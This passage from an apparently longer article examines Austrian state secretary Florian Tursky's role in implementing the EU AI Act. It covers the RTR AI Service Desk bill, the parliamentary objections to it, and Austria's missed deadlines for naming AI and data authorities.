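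There are innocent explanations for Tursky not mentioning the statement. Both debates were about the AI Service Desk, and a politician seeking votes for a bill has little reason to list the faults of the law behind it. Parliament had also received the statement on 3 February, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), so he was not hiding it from members. Still, anyone who heard only Tursky would have thought Austria was entirely happy with the Act.

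The speeches and the statements overlap a little on openness, since Tursky (2024) wanted citizens to know when they were dealing with an AI. Austria's 2022 demand went much further, because a rejected borrower can know that an AI was involved without knowing why it rejected them.

It is unclear who wrote the statements, since neither names a ministry. BMF attributed the first to "Austria". The parliament's entry shows that the Foreign Ministry forwarded the second, but does not show who drafted it. The content suggests two ministries run by the Greens: Justice, responsible for data protection law, and Social Affairs, responsible for consumer protection. The 2022 text is also available on a consumer affairs portal, and when Justice Minister Zadić described her ministry's aims in April 2023, she used much the same words about fundamental and human rights as the statement. The point about keeping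 police work out of a market law may have come from the Interior Ministry, but this is a guess.

All of this evidence is circumstantial. Tursky's office led the work on the Act, so he probably knew about the objections and at least tolerated them. He may have agreed with all of them. But there is no good basis for quoting the statements as his views, especially on biometrics, where his known speeches on the Act contain nothing to compare them with.

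During the negotiations, epicenter.works and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law tried to interest Tursky in surveillance. In their *Open Letter on AI Act & AI Strategy*, they warned him that the draft's exception for national security was too broad and could remove the most troubling AI systems from the law altogether. The final Act has a broad exception of this kind, and Austria didn't object to it in either statement.

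## Preparing Austria before the Act applied

On 20 September 2023, while the trilogue was still going on, Austria's cabinet adopted a package of AI measures. Finance Minister Magnus Brunner and Climate Minister Leonore Gewessler signed the cabinet paper, in which BMK and BMF, their two ministries, promised:

- an AI Service Desk at RTR, to advise on the legal rules for putting AI on the market or into use;
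- a duty to label AI, especially in public administration, which the government would develop before the Act was in force;
- a revised version of the 2021 AI strategy by the middle of 2024;
- basic AI training for the public, using workshops the government had already paid for;
- an AI monitor, to track how the public, companies and consumers use AI and what problems they have with it. Tursky's job was to write the concept.

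The ministries' reason for the package was that Europe couldn't wait until early 2025 for EU rules, because AI would be several times as capable by then. That reason doesn't fit the package well, since nothing in it restricted what a company could build or sell. If waiting was too dangerous, Austria needed a national law with binding duties, and the government didn't propose one. The Act's first bans didn't apply until February 2025. The ministries also argued, more modestly, that regulation creates legal certainty and can give a country's companies a competitive advantage. An advice desk can help with that, and this was the argument Tursky took to parliament.

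The package brought no new money. Ministries were to shift funds within their existing budgets.

The paper lists the desk under the heading "AI authority" but describes it as a service provider for the Finance Ministry. The ministries would plan the powers and resources of the real "authority or authorities" together and settle them with outside legal experts only after the Act was in force. Waiting was defensible in September 2023, when nobody knew the final text, but it meant that the plan for early preparation postponed the only compulsory part.

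### A law for an advice desk

Two MPs from the governing parties, Eva-Maria Himmelbauer of the ÖVP and Süleyman Zorba of the Greens, tabled the bill for the desk on 15 December 2023, a week after the trilogue deal. The parliamentary administration's *Textgegenüberstellung zum Initiativantrag* (ParlDion, 2023) compares the existing legal text with the one they proposed.

RTR would get €700,000 a year for the desk and its advisory board together, adjusted for inflation from 2026. The desk would have two halves because RTR has two managing directors. The media half would publish guidelines, carry out studies and advise organisations on using AI in the media. The telecoms and post half would advise the public on the rules for developing and using AI, and on the technical documentation those rules require. RTR would also run a website presenting AI projects, especially publicly funded ones.

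The board would have eleven members with expertise in ethics, research, economics, law or technology. The Chancellor would appoint three and the finance minister eight. Members would serve four-year terms, receive only their expenses, and advise both the government and RTR.

The desk opened in spring 2024. In May, RTR's managers, Struber and Steinmaurer (2024), presented the desk's first work programme in *KI-Servicestelle*. It included explanations of the Act, checklists, worked examples, advice in individual cases and a series of events. The desk would also study how AI affects cybersecurity and look at AI already in use in high-risk areas. It can tell a company what the law probably requires, but none of the listed tasks involves approving products or fining anyone.

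### What Tursky promised companies

Tursky's main argument for the desk was that it would help small and medium-sized companies. He told the National Council on 31 January 2024 that it would give small Austrian firms legal certainty, because they would not have hundreds of lawyers to advise them on whether their AI was legal, as the big American technology groups would.

"Certainty" is too strong a word, because a later authority or court doesn't have to agree with the desk's advice. But a small firm usually has a more basic problem first, such as finding out whether its software is high-risk, and free advice from people who have read the whole Act is very useful for that.

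He also argued that the desk would enable Austria to "certify" AI solutions under the Act as soon as possible. This would give companies a competitive advantage, he said, because AI they brought to market in Austria would be valid for all of Europe. He repeated this argument in the Federal Council two weeks later.

This doesn't match the law. Providers of most high-risk software declare their own conformity, so an Austrian office usually has nothing to certify. Some systems do need an outside check, mainly certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need independent testing, but a specialised testing body normally issues those certificates. A narrow exception covers some biometric systems of the police and migration authorities, which the market surveillance authority tests itself. So the desk couldn't certify anything, and even a full authority would rarely do so.

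Zorba (2024), who spoke just before Tursky in January, was more careful. He listed advice and analysis as the desk's tasks and put certification and market surveillance "in the more distant future". Read most charitably, Tursky was describing the same future but left out the intermediate steps.

The competitive advantage is doubtful too. A certificate from one EU country counts in all the others, so Austrian and German firms can use testing bodies in either country. A domestic testing body saves firms some travel and perhaps some waiting. Early advice seems a more plausible advantage, and it doesn't depend on certificates.

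Tursky also said in February that the desk would become the AI authority once the Act was in force. This went further than the cabinet paper, which had left open the number of authorities and their roles. The idea has some merit, because the desk's staff would already know the law and the companies. But a firm may hesitate to describe a product of doubtful legality to an office that could later fine it. The Act also requires authorities to work independently, whereas the bill allowed the Chancellor and the finance minister to instruct the desk on much of its work, provided they published the instructions. Turning the desk into an authority would have required another law.

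### Third after Spain and the Netherlands?

In January Tursky said Austria would be the only country besides the Netherlands and Spain with such an institution, and in February he said only those two were similarly far along. *New service centre for artificial intelligence at the RTR-GmbH* (Rozgonyi 2024) repeats the comparison, but it cites parliament and RTR, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

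Spain and the Netherlands had started with supervision, whereas Austria had started with advice. Spain's government approved the statute of a new agency for supervising AI, AESIA, by royal decree in August 2023. The Dutch data protection authority had been coordinating the oversight of algorithms since January 2023, through a department created for the purpose. Neither country could enforce the AI Act yet, because it wasn't law, so Tursky was right that Austria was early by European standards. But Spain, unlike Austria, already had an institution designed to carry out the supervision the Act would require.

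### Haste

The opposition complained most often about procedure. Ministers normally send a draft law out for consultation, so that anyone affected can comment, and attach an assessment of its effects. The Nationalrat's *Neue Servicestelle für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024) records that members of parliament proposed the desk in a motion, and the government parties held no consultation.

Kofler (2024), of the right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ), accused the government of rushing the law through without seeking consensus or consulting the country's competent institutions. He was angrier still that the advisory board had already met, so the Federal Council was only legalising it afterwards. He also suspected that the desk's work on "regulatory frameworks" would involve censorship, but its listed tasks, which are advice and studies, give little support for that.

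Kofler had a point about the board. Zorba told the National Council that the government had presented it in December, and Rozgonyi reported that seven of the eleven members had been appointed while the bill was still before parliament. The Rechnungshof says the board was constituted in February 2024, the month of the Federal Council debate. But Kofler was wrong to say that the board cost €700,000, which is the budget for the whole desk.

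In a motion during the January debate, *Endlich Versprechen umsetzen und nationale Datenstrategie erstellen*, Hoyos-Trauttmansdorff of NEOS wrote that the time pressure seemed to come from Tursky's own schedule, meaning the council election in Innsbruck. Tursky did leave for Innsbruck about six weeks later. This doesn't prove the motive, but the timing is awkward for the government. Almost three months passed between the cabinet paper and the bill, which was enough time for a consultation. The bill then set 1 January 2024 as its starting date, 17 days after it was tabled.

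Himmelbauer (2024) answered the related complaint that parliament was acting before the EU had adopted the Act. She said companies could start preparing because the main duties were already known, including how to classify systems and what to tell users. This answers the timing complaint well, but it doesn't explain why nobody outside the government parties had a chance to comment first. Tursky didn't explain that either. He replied that people usually criticised him for implementing EU law too late, and that this time Austria was, thank God, a little early.

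The harm was probably small, since parliament can easily change an advice office's tasks, but a consultation might have revealed the next problem.

### Who the desk is for

Obrecht (2024), a Social Democrat (SPÖ), gave the Federal Council three examples of people who might need help. A woman applies for a job as a civil engineer, and software rejects her because the company has mostly hired men. A traveller books a hotel, and the price of the flight jumps from €190 to €430 because the seller's software detects that the traveller now needs the flight. Parents find out that boys and girls at school have used AI to make sexual images of their teenage daughter. Obrecht said all of them would go to the desk and hear that it wasn't responsible, because it existed only to help companies.

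Tursky interjected that this was untrue. Obrecht replied that he was a lawyer, that he had read the list of tasks, and that consumers weren't in it.

Both were partly right. According to ParlDion's text, the desk advises "the public", which includes consumers, for whom Struber and Steinmaurer later planned an event. But the advice covers the rules for companies and public bodies that develop or use AI. Obrecht's three cases need someone who can investigate and order a company to stop. Tursky more or less conceded Obrecht's point for the time being when he said in his speech afterwards that people who felt an application had disadvantaged them would be able to turn to the desk once it had become the authority.

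Obrecht also distrusted the government's record. He recalled Kaufhaus Österreich, a state-backed shopping website that had cost €1.3 million and closed, and Tursky's three failed attempts on camera to set up the state's digital identity on a journalist's phone. His more serious criticism came from researchers at the Technical University in Vienna. One had called the government's claims about its AI spending self-deception to some degree, because the government counted projects that merely had computers and data in their names.

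### Employers and workers

Only experts could sit on the board, but the Social Democrats also wanted a role for the "social partners", the chambers and associations that represent employers and workers and traditionally have a say in Austrian economic policy.

Tursky called this a misunderstanding. He thought the board should judge ethical, technical and legal questions on scientific grounds, while the social partners should be involved in the AI strategy and the training programme. They would also have a separate forum with NGOs and data protection advocates. His office had emailed members a chart of all these bodies the day before the January debate, which left them little time to study it.

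More than 30 people from 23 associations attended the forum's first session in March 2024, according to the Rechnungshof. But the forum is a place for exchange, while the board has the legal task of advising the government on its strategy and priorities. The Social Democrats had asked for a seat on the board. Tursky himself had named AI at work as one example of a coming problem, so asking for a labour representative there was not absurd.

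### Late on other laws

Hoyos-Trauttmansdorff raised the objection that proved most relevant. Austria had still not implemented the Data Governance Act, an EU law on sharing and reusing data, or named the central information point that the law requires. In an earlier motion, NEOS said that Austria had slept through this law, which had applied since 24 September 2023.

Tursky admitted the delay but said he had received the task only a few months earlier. He promised to present a data strategy, along with the missing appointments, by the end of March 2024. His excuse is somewhat weak, because Brunner's list of December 2022 had already assigned him the national data strategy, though he may have meant only the Data Governance Act. He missed the deadline, and in June 2024, after he had left, the Rechnungshof found only a draft of the strategy. Austria later published the strategy, but FORWIT's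 *Data Access Act*, a statement by the government's advisory council on science and technology, described the accompanying law as still a draft and overdue under EU law.

Tursky told Hoyos-Trauttmansdorff that the AI Act was different because Austria was acting before the law was in force. That was true of the desk, but Austria had failed to appoint the bodies that the Data Governance Act required, and it would soon fail to appoint those that the AI Act required.

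### The smaller promises

The government started revising its AI strategy in October 2023 but missed its mid-2024 target. In November 2024 it published an implementation plan with 47 measures, which made the old strategy more concrete without changing its goals. The Rechnungshof welcomed the plan as a first overview but criticised it for lacking measurable indicators, costs and a timetable, which will make it hard to tell whether the plan has been carried out.

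Austria did not introduce the labelling duty before the Act. To prepare for the duty, the Finance Ministry had surveyed AI in the federal administration in 2023 and found 31 items, including 17 services in use or development and three chatbots. In June 2024, weeks before the Act entered into force, the duty was still "in planning", and none of the bodies the Rechnungshof examined had a general rule requiring staff to label their use of AI. By early 2025 the ministries were discussing the Chancellery's scheme for classifying systems. The Act's own duty to identify chatbots has applied since August 2026, so Austria has lost the chance to act first.

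The AI monitor was also being planned in June 2024, and the Chancellery still called it planned in early 2025. It is unclear whether Tursky finished his concept. He announced 4,500 planned training workshops for 2024, with a strong focus on AI. Rozgonyi had expected a sandbox in early 2024, but in June 2024 it was still awaiting a law.

### The missing authority

During the Rechnungshof's audit in spring 2024, the digital section was writing a paper on the options for the authority. It planned to divide the work among several existing bodies, and whether the desk would get any official powers was undecided. This differed from Tursky's prediction about four months earlier that the desk would become the authority. The auditors warned of overlaps and recommended a clear division of responsibilities, which the Chancellery promised to consider.

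Austria then missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for designating its authorities under the Act. That October, *Der AI Act* (Schreiber, 2025), a presentation for businesses, described RTR's AI service desk as a place for information and support, the same words RTR's managers had used in May 2024. The following March, in *AI Act Readiness*, Wazir (2026) asked a conference at Vienna's Chamber of Labour whether authorities and companies were ready for the Act. According to DLA Piper, Austria had not notified the Commission of any authorities even after the July 2026 amendment.

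Tursky was not directly responsible for the missed deadline. He had left office more than 16 months earlier, and the digital brief had passed to Plakolm and then, in March 2025, to Alexander Pröll. An election and five months of coalition talks took up much of the year that the 2023 package had left for the job. Other member states were also late in setting up their authorities, which was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. But Tursky did help choose the order of work, and starting on the authority earlier, even with a provisional draft, would have left his successors less to do.

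RTR's service desk is still operating. Its website, *Service Desk for Artificial Intelligence*, covers the 2026 amendment and offers guides to the Act, a newsletter and an open-source chatbot that answers questions about the law. This is probably most of what a company that wants to comply needs at the moment.

The gap matters more for people with a complaint. The Act binds companies in Austria whether or not there is an authority, and the Commission supervises general-purpose models. The duties for most high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027, so compliance can't be checked yet. But the bans and the rules on chatbots and deepfakes already apply, and the national market surveillance authority is mainly responsible for enforcing them. The bans now also cover AI systems like the one in Obrecht's third example. The parents in his story can go to the police or the data protection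 authority, but they would still have no office to turn to under the AI Act.

Tursky's plan to certify AI in Austria for all of Europe also has to wait, because a testing body must apply to its own country's notifying authority before it can issue certificates under the Act.
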